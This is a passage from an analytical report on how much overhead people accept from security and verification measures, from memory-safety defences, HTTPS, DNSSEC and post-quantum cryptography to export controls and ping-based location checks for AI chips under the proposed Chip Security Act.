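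Szekeres and colleagues collected the overheads that the developers of various defences had reported. Each is the extra time a protected program takes to run standard tests, as a share of the time it takes without protection:

| Defence | What it does | Average overhead | Worst case | In use in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable data | The processor refuses to run data as instructions | 0% | 0% | Yes |
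| Stack cookies | Detect overflows that reach a return address | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| Shadow stack | Keeps a second copy of return addresses | 5% | 12% | No |
| Full address randomisation (32-bit) | Moves the whole program to unpredictable places in memory | 10% | 26% | No |
| Control-flow integrity | Allows jumps only to approved destinations | 16% | 45% | No |
| Baggy Bounds | Checks the limits of each block of data | 60% | 127% | No |
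| SoftBound | Checks the limits of every reference to data | 67% | 150% | No |

SoftBound makes a 60-second job take about 100 seconds. Stack cookies slow a program much less because they only check whether a secret number, stored beside the address the program will return to after a subroutine, has changed. If it has, the program stops.

These figures are rough, since the developers used different machines and sometimes different programs. The tests also keep the processor constantly busy. A program that mostly waits for a disk or network would slow down less, so a developer can report a low overhead by testing such programs.

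The table supports a stricter limit than 10%. The average overhead of every defence in use rounded to zero, and even the shadow stack, at 5%, was unused. Szekeres and colleagues conclude that only defences with negligible overhead caught on. Their evidence for the 5% limit is the rules of a Microsoft contest for new defences, which show what one large buyer asked for rather than what users had tolerated.

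Besides slowing programs, SoftBound could raise false alarms when a protected program used an unprotected library, and a defence that crashes working software is useless to most companies. Address randomisation shows the effect of slowdown more clearly. The developers of most versions of Linux already randomised the location of shared libraries, with almost no slowdown. They left the main program at a fixed address, which lets attackers get around the rest of the defence, because moving it would have slowed 32-bit machines by 10% on average.

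Some defences doubled the memory a program needed, but Szekeres and colleagues considered this a much smaller problem for most applications than lost speed.

### What happened to the rejected defences

Several of these defences spread once engineers had reduced their overhead, so users didn't have to tolerate more slowdown. Watson, Baldwin and colleagues (2025), in *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety*, list control-flow integrity and hardware-supported safe stacks among the industry's current best practices. Linux distributions began to randomise the memory layout of whole programs by default on 64-bit processors, where the slowdown is much smaller.

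Google did the same with limit checks, reporting in 2024 that adding them to the standard C++ library had slowed its services by an average of 0.3%. The checks cover less than SoftBound's, but they run across hundreds of millions of lines of code. For an operator with a million servers, a 0.3% slowdown is like losing about 3,000 of them.

Rebert (2026), a member of Google's memory-safety team, says in the talk *Memory Safety at Scale* that this type of hardening has acceptable overhead. The overhead of more complete protection is still too high. Rebert quotes estimates that Fil-C, a system that makes existing C programs memory-safe, uses one to four times as many processor cycles and three to six times as much memory.

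A company can avoid most of the runtime slowdown by rewriting its software in a safer language such as Rust. But Watson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. Memory errors have made up about two thirds of critical vulnerabilities in major systems for more than two decades. Watson and colleagues partly blame a market failure, in which buyers have no shared terms for demanding memory safety, so sellers gain little by providing it. The low tolerance for slowdown may therefore reflect customers' difficulty in seeing the benefit as well as their dislike of the slowdown itself.

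### The processor fixes of 2018

In January 2018, researchers revealed Meltdown and Spectre, two groups of flaws in the processors of most computers. Processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. The flaws let a malicious program use traces of this early work to read other programs' secrets.

The fixes removed some of the speed gained by guessing. In early tests by the software company Red Hat, they slowed some workloads by less than 2% and others, such as busy databases, by up to 19%. Operating-system makers switched the fixes on by default, and many users kept them even when the slowdown was above 10%. Operators who had already bought the machines could not easily replace them with unaffected ones, and the threat was publicly known.

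Some operators switched the fixes off, particularly on machines that ran only their own trusted software. In 2019, Linux added a single setting that disables them all. Nobody seems to have counted how many operators use it.

Developers have also scaled back some protections to recover speed. In November 2018, another fix for Spectre slowed some programs by as much as 50%. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, objected, and within weeks the developers stopped applying it to every program by default. In 2025, Intel and the makers of Ubuntu, a version of Linux, removed a Spectre protection from software for Intel's graphics chips to regain up to 20% of performance, after judging that other fixes made it unnecessary.

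The 10% rule is therefore a reasonable guide to which new defences people will adopt, but a poor guide to how much slowdown they will accept from an automatic fix. Operators have to make an effort to adopt a new defence, but they get an automatic fix unless they make an effort to refuse it.

### How HTTPS became normal

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. The site presents a certificate in which a certificate authority (a company or non-profit that browser makers trust) confirms which cryptographic key belongs to that site.

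In 2010, Google switched its email service to HTTPS by default without adding machines. It reported that encryption used less than 1% of the processor load on the machines handling the connections and added less than 2% to network traffic. Many site owners had believed that encryption would greatly increase the computing power they needed.

Much of the web still remained unencrypted for years, so the extra processing can't have been the main obstacle. A certificate often cost tens or hundreds of dollars a year, and somebody had to install and renew it. If the owner forgot to renew it, visitors saw a security warning. A small site with nothing obvious to protect gained little from all this expense and work.

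Free, automatic certificates removed most of this burden. The network company Cloudflare began offering free certificates to its customers in 2014, and the non-profit Let's Encrypt opened to the public in late 2015. Sponsors, including browser makers, pay for Let's Encrypt's staff and machines.

Browser makers also put unencrypted sites at a disadvantage. Google began ranking HTTPS sites slightly higher in searches in 2014, and in 2018 its Chrome browser started labelling all unencrypted pages "Not secure". The main browsers supported a faster version of the web's basic protocol only over encrypted connections, so a site that switched could become faster.

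According to Let's Encrypt, the share of page loads using HTTPS rose from 58% in June 2017 to 81% in early 2020. heise online's *Cloudflare Report* gives a more recent share of over 95% of connections, based on Cloudflare's traffic. Free certificates and pressure from browsers arrived at almost the same time, so these figures don't show how much each contributed. Both made HTTPS more attractive to site owners without much reducing the overhead of encryption.

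### Why DNSSEC spread slowly

The domain name system (DNS) translates a name such as example.com into a computer's numerical address. An attacker who forges the answer can send visitors to the wrong machine. DNSSEC prevents this by adding a digital signature to each answer.

DNSSEC, which uses digital signatures to verify the internet's domain name records, takes little computing power. The owner of a domain can sign its records in advance, and a resolver, the server that looks up names for users, can check an answer once and reuse it for thousands of people. The operators of the DNS signed its top level in 2010, but only about one in twenty .com domains has DNSSEC. Roughly a third of internet users rely on resolvers that check the signatures.

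The incentives to adopt DNSSEC are weaker than those for HTTPS. It protects users only if the domain owner signs the domain and the user's resolver checks the signature, so neither benefits unless the other also takes part. Browsers show no warning when a signature is missing. Most sites have HTTPS, which already exposes many of the attacks that DNSSEC would stop.

Domain owners who adopt DNSSEC do, however, risk an outage so that other people's resolvers can verify their records. If a signature is wrong or expires, resolvers that check it treat the whole domain as unreachable. When the messaging company Slack tried to introduce DNSSEC in 2021, some users couldn't reach its service for up to a day.

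The registry that manages Dutch domains ending in .nl gave the companies that sell them a small discount for each name signed with DNSSEC, and owners have now signed more than half of all .nl domains. The technology is the same for .com, so the lower rate of signing there suggests that weak incentives held DNSSEC back more than its overhead did.

### Certificate Transparency and who pays for it

HTTPS relies on certificate authorities. In 2011, attackers broke into one of them, the Dutch company DigiNotar, issued themselves a false certificate for Google, and used it to spy on people in Iran. Certificate Transparency, a response to such cases, is a true verification system in which anyone can check the certificate authorities.

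Before issuing a certificate, an authority submits it to at least two public logs run by independent organisations. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) explains that each log returns a signed receipt, which the site sends to browsers with its certificate. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

The cost falls on several parties:

| Who pays | What they pay for |
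|---|---|
| Log operators, including Google, Cloudflare and some certificate authorities | Servers, storage and staff |
| Certificate authorities | Submitting each certificate and handling failures |
| Websites and visitors | Sending and checking two extra signatures on a new connection |
| Site owners | Watching the logs, and the exposure of their domain names |

Log operators receive no fee from most of the people they protect. Google and Cloudflare can justify paying for logs because their businesses depend on a trustworthy web. When Let's Encrypt launched a log in 2019, Sectigo, a competing certificate authority, paid a significant part of the cost.

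Certificate authorities comply because Chrome and Apple's Safari have rejected new certificates without receipts since 2018. An authority that refused would lose nearly all its customers (R in the earlier model), while compliance adds little to the cost of a certificate (c).

Some companies objected because a log entry can reveal the name of an internal server or an unannounced product. Browser makers did not allow certificate authorities to hide such names, but a company can request a certificate that covers all the names under its domain without listing them.

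The logs help only if somebody checks them. In February 2024, the Croatian certificate authority Fina began issuing unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public resolver. The certificates were in the logs, but nobody reported them until September 2025, and Cloudflare admitted that its monitoring had failed. Publishing evidence costs the checked party little, but the verifier still has to pay for staff or software to examine it.

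### The post-quantum migration

A large enough quantum computer could break the cryptography that most secure connections have used for decades. Post-quantum cryptography relies on different mathematics, and the US standards institute NIST published the first standards for it in 2024. Websites need it both to agree on a secret key with the browser and to prove their identity.

The new method of agreeing on a key often takes less processor time than the old one but sends more data. At the lowest security level, the two sides exchange 1,568 bytes instead of 64. The version that browsers use adds about 1.1 kB in one direction and 1.2 kB in the other. According to Cloudflare, Chrome's developers found that the handshake, in which a browser and site set up a connection, took 4% longer.

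Proof of identity is harder, because a first visit to Cloudflare's own site involves five signatures and two public keys. Cloudflare's *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC, all 2,420 bytes of it* gives a size of 2,420 bytes for one signature under the leading new standard, compared with 64 bytes for a common current type. Replacing all the signatures and keys with post-quantum versions would add about 15 kB to the handshake. About a third of that would come from the two Certificate Transparency receipts, so a verification system that adds almost no overhead today would add a noticeable amount.

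In an earlier experiment, Cloudflare found that 9 kB of extra certificate data slowed the handshake by about 15%, which it called workable but far from ideal. Performance drops sharply at around 10 kB because a server sends only a limited amount of data before it waits for a reply. Chrome's developers capped any increase in handshake time at 10%. If that cap covers both the key exchange and the certificates, the key exchange has already used 4 of the 10 percentage points.

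All these percentages are relative to handshake time, which is a small part of the time it takes to load a large page. If a handshake takes 100 milliseconds and the page takes two seconds, a 15% slower handshake makes the page less than 1% slower. Amazon researchers have argued for this reason that the delay hardly matters. Cloudflare replies that most connections are small. Only 15.5% of those it examined transferred more than 100 kB, and the median new connection received 8.1 kB from the server, so an extra 15 kB would nearly triple the data received.

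The additional data would use only 0.5% of Cloudflare's network capacity. It would be a bigger problem for visitors with poor mobile reception, because extra data can keep a page from loading at all.

### Who has switched

The share of Cloudflare's human traffic that uses post-quantum key agreement has grown quickly:

| Date | Share |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 1.8% |
| October 2025 | Over 50% |
| March 2026 | Over 60% |
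| December 2026 | 73% |

The March figure comes from InfoQ (2026), which also reports that Cloudflare doesn't charge extra for the protection. The latest figure comes from GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). Most users got the 4% slower handshake without choosing it, because their browser or phone updated itself and Cloudflare had already turned on the protection at its end.

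Adoption is much lower where somebody has to act. In October 2025, only 3.7% of the servers that Cloudflare's customers run behind its network supported the new method. Cloudflare's biggest job was upgrading its own internal connections, for which it asked every engineering team to stop and review its products. Many teams found that ordinary software updates had already made the change, but checking took time. Measurements of handshakes don't include those staff hours.

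Broken connections delayed the switch more than slow ones. Some older network equipment fails when a browser's first message doesn't fit in one packet, and Cloudflare estimates that Chrome could have begun its rollout five years earlier without this problem. Cloudflare also chose not to use a faster set-up method by default for connections to its customers' servers, because it would have broken 0.05% of them. Operators may refuse a change that breaks one connection in 2,000 even if they would accept one that slows every connection by several percent.

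Websites have barely begun to adopt post-quantum proof of identity. Westerbaan (2026), in *The road ahead to a fully post-quantum Internet*, counted no post-quantum certificates on the public web in May and expected wide deployment in early 2027. Operators also had less reason to hurry than with encryption, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later, but can't forge a site's identity until the old signatures are breakable. In 2025, Cloudflare expected the vast majority of operators to leave post-quantum authentication off unless its performance came much closer to that of current methods.

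Engineers are therefore trying to shrink the overhead. With Merkle Tree Certificates, an authority adds many certificates to one log and signs a summary of the whole log. A site sends a proof of under 800 bytes that its certificate is in the log. This proof replaces every signature except the one the site makes for the handshake. Browsers fetch the signed summary separately and reuse it. Because the public log is part of the certificate, the design doesn't need separate transparency receipts. Cloudflare thinks it could be faster than the current system.

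### How a nearer threat changed the timetable

On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), both are moving their own migration from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, and critical systems will finish earlier.

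Other organisations had already reacted. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to switch faster to quantum-resistant encryption, and warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, 2026). Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported a faster switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The next day Cloudflare (2026) brought its own deadline forward from 2029 to 2027. It had chosen 2029 only in April, after advances in quantum computing research.

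This is good evidence that a nearer threat makes operators accept more overhead. The expected harm from waiting rose that week, while the new signatures were no smaller and the engineering work was no easier.

Migrating sooner costs more. If a migration costs $10 million and the company could otherwise earn 8% a year on that money, spending it now instead of in three years costs about $2 million in today's money. Any extra pay for rushed work or early replacement of equipment would add to that.

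The announcements are still promises, and none of the companies has said what the faster switch will cost. Anthropic and OpenAI also know details of the weaknesses that other operators don't, and would look careless if they found a flaw and left their own systems exposed. The companies also haven't agreed to tolerate a much slower internet. Cloudflare has accepted an earlier, more hurried migration, but it is still trying to avoid the 15% delay and aims to be ready to issue the compact certificates by the end of March 2027.

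### Protecting oneself and reassuring others

The main objection to applying the 10% rule to AI verification is that most security measures protect the party they slow down. A company that accepts a 5% slowdown to block attackers suffers fewer break-ins, but an AI company that accepts the same slowdown to prove that it is obeying a rule benefits only if the verifier gives it something in return.

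The distinction isn't perfect. Cloud companies rent space on the same machine to customers who don't trust each other, and the 2018 fixes kept those customers' data apart. The companies accepted the slowdown partly to reassure these customers, who were paying for that reassurance. Certificate authorities accept public logs for a similar reason, since browsers would otherwise reject their certificates. DNSSEC shows that even a small overhead may be too much when whoever bears it gets little in return.

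A nearer threat may also affect governments differently. Anthropic and OpenAI reduced their own exposure by hurrying their migration, whether or not anyone else followed. A government alarmed by a rival's AI might want stricter checks on the rival and still refuse to slow its own laboratories. The alarm would make it more willing to accept verification only if it believed that the rival would accept the same checks and that the checks would work.

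The 10% rule also comes mainly from software whose users seldom need their processor's full speed. An AI data centre sells its throughput, so a 10% loss would cost the $1 billion centre in the earlier example $50 million a year, or half its profit. Confidential computing reduces throughput by a few percent, which would easily pass the 10% test, but an operator with no customer, regulator or rival to convince would have little reason to accept even that loss.

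## How much checking do exporters accept, and when do buyers go elsewhere?

A customer who dislikes an exporter's checks can buy from another country. The United States has restricted exports of satellites, encryption and AI chips, and each time American companies warned that foreign rivals would take their customers.

Export controls use three main tools. A licence is a government's permission for a sale. In an end-use check, officials visit the buyer to see whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be. Re-export rules require the buyer to get permission before passing the goods on, sometimes even when they are only a small part of the buyer's own product.

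### Paying for checks and losing sales

Suppose an exporter sells goods worth $100 million a year and keeps 20% as profit. Licence applications, visits and research on customers cost it $1 million a year. If the government also refuses a fifth of its sales, the exporter loses another $4 million in profit. An industry group could truthfully say that export controls cost the company $5 million a year, but perfectly efficient checks would save only $1 million of that.

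A buyer that needs a satellite by a fixed date may treat a six-month wait for a licence as a refusal and buy elsewhere, even if the government would eventually have approved the sale.

A buyer that the government will never approve gets nothing from the regime (R is zero in the earlier model), so it has no reason to accept any overhead. It can only smuggle, buy elsewhere or do without.

Better checks can sometimes allow sales that would otherwise be refused. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues that the United States has to restrict chip exports to dozens of countries because it has few other ways to prevent smuggling and misuse. The paper proposes looser limits on chips that are harder to smuggle or misuse. If an extra $1 million of checks let the exporter in the example recover half its refused sales, the company would gain $2 million in profit, more than the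 checks cost.

### Satellites after 1999

In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built communications satellite crashed just after launch. Two American companies, Loral and Hughes, helped investigate the crash and an earlier failure, and a congressional committee concluded that their advice could help China build better missiles. Congress responded by putting all satellites and their parts on the munitions list, which the State Department uses to control weapons. The change took effect in March 1999.

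American manufacturers then needed a licence to ship a satellite or to discuss its technical details with a foreign customer or insurer. The Defense Department sent monitors to foreign launches at the manufacturer's expense. Bigelow Aerospace, which launched an experimental space module from Russia in 2006, complained that guards had to watch the module's aluminium stand, which it compared to a coffee table.

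The re-export rule probably mattered more to foreign manufacturers. A single listed American part put a whole European satellite under American export controls, and the United States would not let such a satellite go to China for launch. Chinese rockets were cheap, so the ban was a large loss for some buyers.

The French manufacturer Alcatel, whose space business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, responded by designing satellites without listed American parts. The first, Apstar 6, was launched on a Chinese rocket in 2005. Chinese operators bought several more, and customers in Indonesia and Europe also launched satellites of this design from China.

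Avoiding American parts proved difficult. In 2013 the American electronics maker Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million to settle charges of unlicensed exports, including parts that had ended up in these satellites. Thales blamed its American suppliers for classifying the parts wrongly, and stopped offering the design.

In a survey that the Commerce Department and the Air Force published in 2007, American space companies reported spending about $49 million a year on complying with export controls between 2003 and 2006. They attributed about $590 million a year in lost foreign sales to the controls, 12 times as much. Only part of that revenue would have been profit, but at a 10% margin the lost sales would still have cost the companies more than compliance did.

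In 2012 the Aerospace Industries Association, which represents manufacturers, estimated a much higher loss of $21 billion in satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009, or roughly $2 billion a year. The American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from more than 60% in the late 1990s to around 40% by the mid-2000s.

Some of that fall might have happened without export controls. Demand for communications satellites dropped after the telecoms crash of 2000 and 2001, and European governments supported their own manufacturers, which were becoming more competitive anyway. Companies answering a survey may also blame export controls for contracts they lost on price. The $21 billion is therefore best read as an upper estimate from an interested party.

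In 2013 Congress let the president move satellites off the munitions list, and in 2014 most commercial communications satellites moved to the Commerce Department's more flexible controls. For most destinations, a small American part no longer brought a whole foreign satellite under American control. The reform therefore reduced the delays and re-export restrictions that were driving away customers in friendly countries, but kept the ban on launches from China, which Congress cared about most. SpaceX has since transformed how satellites are built and launched, so we can't tell from later market shares how much the reform helped.

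### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States also treated strong encryption as a weapon. In the early 1990s, companies could easily export encryption software only if its keys were at most 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. Netscape therefore offered a browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and one with 40-bit keys to everyone else.

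In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit key from the export browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The weak version ran as fast as the strong one and required no visits or paperwork from its users, but it didn't give foreign buyers the security they had wanted encryption for.

In 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which offered strong encryption for telephone calls, with 80-bit keys, but gave the government a way to decrypt them. Two federal agencies would each hold half of a code for each chip, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could forge the data that identified a chip to investigators, so that their calls stayed encrypted and investigators couldn't decrypt them. The main buyer of Clipper telephones was the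 US government.

Lotus tried a compromise in the export version of its office software, Notes, which used 64-bit keys but gave 24 of the bits, in encrypted form, to the US government. American intelligence then had to guess only 40 bits, which took about 17 million times less work than guessing the full 64, as other attackers had to. Lotus announced the arrangement in 1996, but it still caused an outcry in Sweden the next year, when the press reported that members of parliament and officials were using the program.

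Foreign suppliers offered alternatives. The German company Brokat sold software that let banks add strong encryption to American browsers, whose own encryption was weak. In 1999, a survey led by researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of these products used strong encryption.

Estimates of lost sales again varied widely. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, judged in 1996 that the controls cost American companies at least a few hundred million dollars a year. Two years later the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, forecast losses of $35 billion to $96 billion over five years. Most of the gap arises because the Council gave a cautious minimum, while the Institute made a speculative forecast that covered the wider economy and relied on assumptions about how quickly electronic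 commerce would grow.

In January 2000 the US government allowed companies to export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a one-time technical review. Companies still had to report some sales, and embargoes on a few countries remained. American software came to dominate much of the world market under these lighter checks. Buyers didn't leave when only a review and some reporting remained, which is good evidence that they had objected to weak products and government access.

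### How a reply can limit a chip's location

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Once a chip leaves the factory, however, it may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, any of which can divert it. Regulators would like a way to check where a chip is without visiting it. (Checking what the chip computes is a different and harder problem.)

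Satellite navigation signals are weak inside data centres and easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that one successful attack on GPS costs about $200. To locate a chip, it recommends measuring how long the chip takes to reply to a message (a "ping") from a computer at a known location (a "landmark").

A ping system works roughly as follows:

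1. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random message.
2. The chip signs the message with a secret key that its manufacturer stored inside it, which proves that this chip replied.
3. The landmark halves the time between sending and receiving to estimate the one-way delay.
4. It multiplies that delay by the speed of a signal to get the greatest distance the chip could be from the landmark.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip with a one-way delay of T milliseconds can be at most 200 × T km away. A detour or a busy network makes the reply slower, which makes the limit larger but never too small. IAPS illustrates this using real delays to a landmark in Osaka:

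| Chip's actual location | One-way delay | Greatest possible distance | Can the verifier rule out China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 933 km | Yes |
| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km | No |

The long delay could mean that the other chip is in Shanghai, or that it is in Tokyo with a bad connection, so the verifier would have to investigate.

To make a chip in Shanghai look as if it were in Tokyo, a smuggler would have to speed up its reply. Slowing the reply down is easy, but it makes the chip look farther away. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so even a perfectly straight fibre would take 6.8 milliseconds, and the verifier still couldn't rule out China. A radio or laser link travels at up to 300 km per millisecond and could in principle take about 4.5 milliseconds, slightly less than the real chip in Tokyo would take. Switching the signal between fibre and radio would use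 up some of that advantage.

The verifier could defeat this trick by assuming that every signal travels at 300 km per millisecond. But the limit for the honest chip in Tokyo would then grow to 1,400 km, which would include Shanghai. IAPS found in informal tests that more than half of honest chips might fail such a strict check. Another landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem, because the honest chip could reply to it much faster.

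More landmarks also improve accuracy. An unsigned proposal also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites research that located devices to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. It recommends sending about 20 pings in a row and using only the fastest, which removes much of the delay caused by busy networks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres.

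Pings can't find a chip that is switched off, and IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that they give little information during shipping and storage. Since smugglers often divert chips in transit, the verifier may learn of a diversion only when a chip fails to appear at its declared site. A missing reply may also have an innocent cause. If 1% of a million honestly owned chips were offline for repairs or resale, the system would flag 10,000.

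### What tracking would cost

IAPS estimated that a ping system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, instead concludes that regulators could deploy location verification for a "feasible but non-trivial cost".

The number and price of the landmarks explain much of the difference. IAPS assumed several dozen at most, and tentatively priced each at $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. A later IAPS estimate, which Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports, is 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each. CSET's range is 39 to 500, according to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026). Over four years, landmarks alone would then cost:

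| Assumptions | Landmarks | Cost over four years |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS's 2024 prices | 50 | $0.5–1.5 million |
| IAPS's later price and number | 100–500 | $10–50 million |
| CSET's number at IAPS's later price | 39–500 | $4–50 million |

These are estimates multiplied together, because nobody has yet run such a system worldwide. Renting existing cloud servers could make such a system cheaper. Transformer describes a demonstration on NVIDIA's H100 chips that used Google's ordinary cloud service.

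The two reports also describe different systems. IAPS estimated the cost of a narrow test of whether chips are outside restricted countries. CSET wants a single organisation to know where each chip should be, even after several resales, a certified third party to run the landmarks, and inspectors to investigate suspicious results. The staff for those tasks would probably cost more than the servers.

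CSET compared pings with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Feldgoise told Tavenner (*Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026) that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The simulations depend on assumptions about smuggling and detection, but the result is fairly robust because it held in every scenario. Inspectors are still useful for following up leads, because only a visit can confirm that the chips in a rack are the right ones.

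Even the higher figures are small compared with the value of the trade. If American companies exported a million advanced chips a year at $30,000 each, 500 landmarks would cost $12.50 per chip, or 0.04% of the price. If staff and inspections cost ten times as much as the landmarks, the total would still be under 0.5%. Replying to an occasional ping should also take almost none of a chip's throughput.

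Security is a more serious objection. R Street argues that the system would put customers' data at risk by opening a network path into the chip's hardware-protected area. Attackers could also target the landmarks. CSET prefers to put the ping function in firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. Ordinary software would be cheaper but less secure, and new hardware would be safer but couldn't cover chips already sold. The cost estimates leave out what may be the largest risk to buyers, which is that a firmware flaw could expose data worth far more than $12.50 per chip.

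### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would have required advanced chips to have security mechanisms before export and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion. Companies would have had 180 days to comply.

In March 2026, a House committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's definition of a chip security mechanism, which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. The bill therefore doesn't force every company to use pings, and some might be able to use inspections or signed declarations instead, if the department allows them.

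The bill also doesn't require a way to disable chips remotely. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the campaign group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a clause that rules out interpreting the bill as requiring a "kill switch" or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a set area.

Chip companies have objected from the start. In July 2025 industry groups told Congress that the tracking requirements were "burdensome" and could cost too much without achieving their aims. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

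Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account that November. According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), NVIDIA's representatives told Foster in technical discussions that "of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster has a reason to present the bill as practical, just as the association has a reason to present it as impractical.

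NVIDIA's later conduct supports Foster's account. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free. It covers more than 100,000 chips. According to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026), it estimates where chips are from server data and communication delays.

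The announcement doesn't show how well tracking would resist a determined smuggler. NVIDIA has given no start date, and Voltgrid News reports that only the company's two newest generations of chips support the signed statements the tool relies on. A skilled attacker might also make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. It is therefore fair to call a perfectly secure worldwide system "infeasible", but not a tool that can usually tell which country an honest customer's chips are in.

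The March version of the bill requires only techniques that are feasible and appropriate when it becomes law. The dispute matters mainly because it will influence how strict a technique the Commerce Department chooses.

Congress had not passed the bill by 4 December 2026, but its prospects had improved. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a report that Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled support for a group of chip bills. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), he was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed to attach the chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

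One of the accompanying bills would bar sales of NVIDIA's more powerful Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. If this ban and the tracking requirement become law together, any fall in foreign sales will be hard to attribute to tracking, because the ban could also have caused it.

### How many chips do smugglers move?

Nobody knows how many restricted chips reach China, because investigators can count only the cases they discover. The available figures measure different things:

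| Source | What it measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2023 | Simulated smuggling per year | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips |
| Estimate cited by Tavenner | Chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 | Over 450,000 |
| Juniewicz | Gap in trade records with Malaysia, 2024–2025 | About $3 billion |
| Financial Times, cited by Transformer | Chips reaching China in three months | $1 billion |

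The think tank CNAS (2023) made its estimate before there was much evidence, and warned that it was highly uncertain. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such mismatches can have innocent causes, but the pattern fits smuggling.

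If the missing servers cost $35,000 per chip, $3.2 billion would buy about 90,000 chips, a fifth of the 450,000. The two estimates can both be right if smugglers also use other routes. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) identifies purchases by Chinese universities and shipments through Southeast Asia, and examines who owns an importer that brought in $4.6 billion worth of chips.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

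Some Chinese companies can rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. A location check would not catch this, because the chips are where they are supposed to be. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect in November, therefore requires a licence to supply chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although American companies operating there can report instead.

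The limit on renting is 12 million points of processing performance, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). An H100 scores about 15,800 points, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The rule also requires data centres to investigate who owns their customers, because a Chinese company could try to stay below the limit by renting smaller amounts from several data centres.

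### China and the H20

NVIDIA designed the H20 as a weaker chip that it could legally sell to China. The United States blocked those sales in April 2025 and decided to allow them again in July. At the end of that month, Chinese officials summoned NVIDIA to explain the chip's security risks. According to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025), they wanted to discuss American efforts to track chips and other alleged risks.

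NVIDIA said its chips contained no backdoors (hidden means of access) or kill switches, and Chinese officials published no evidence of any. No law required the H20 to report its location, but the proposed Chip Security Act gave the officials a plausible reason to ask what American chips might do in future. Reuters reported two weeks later that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers, which is unlikely to have reassured them.

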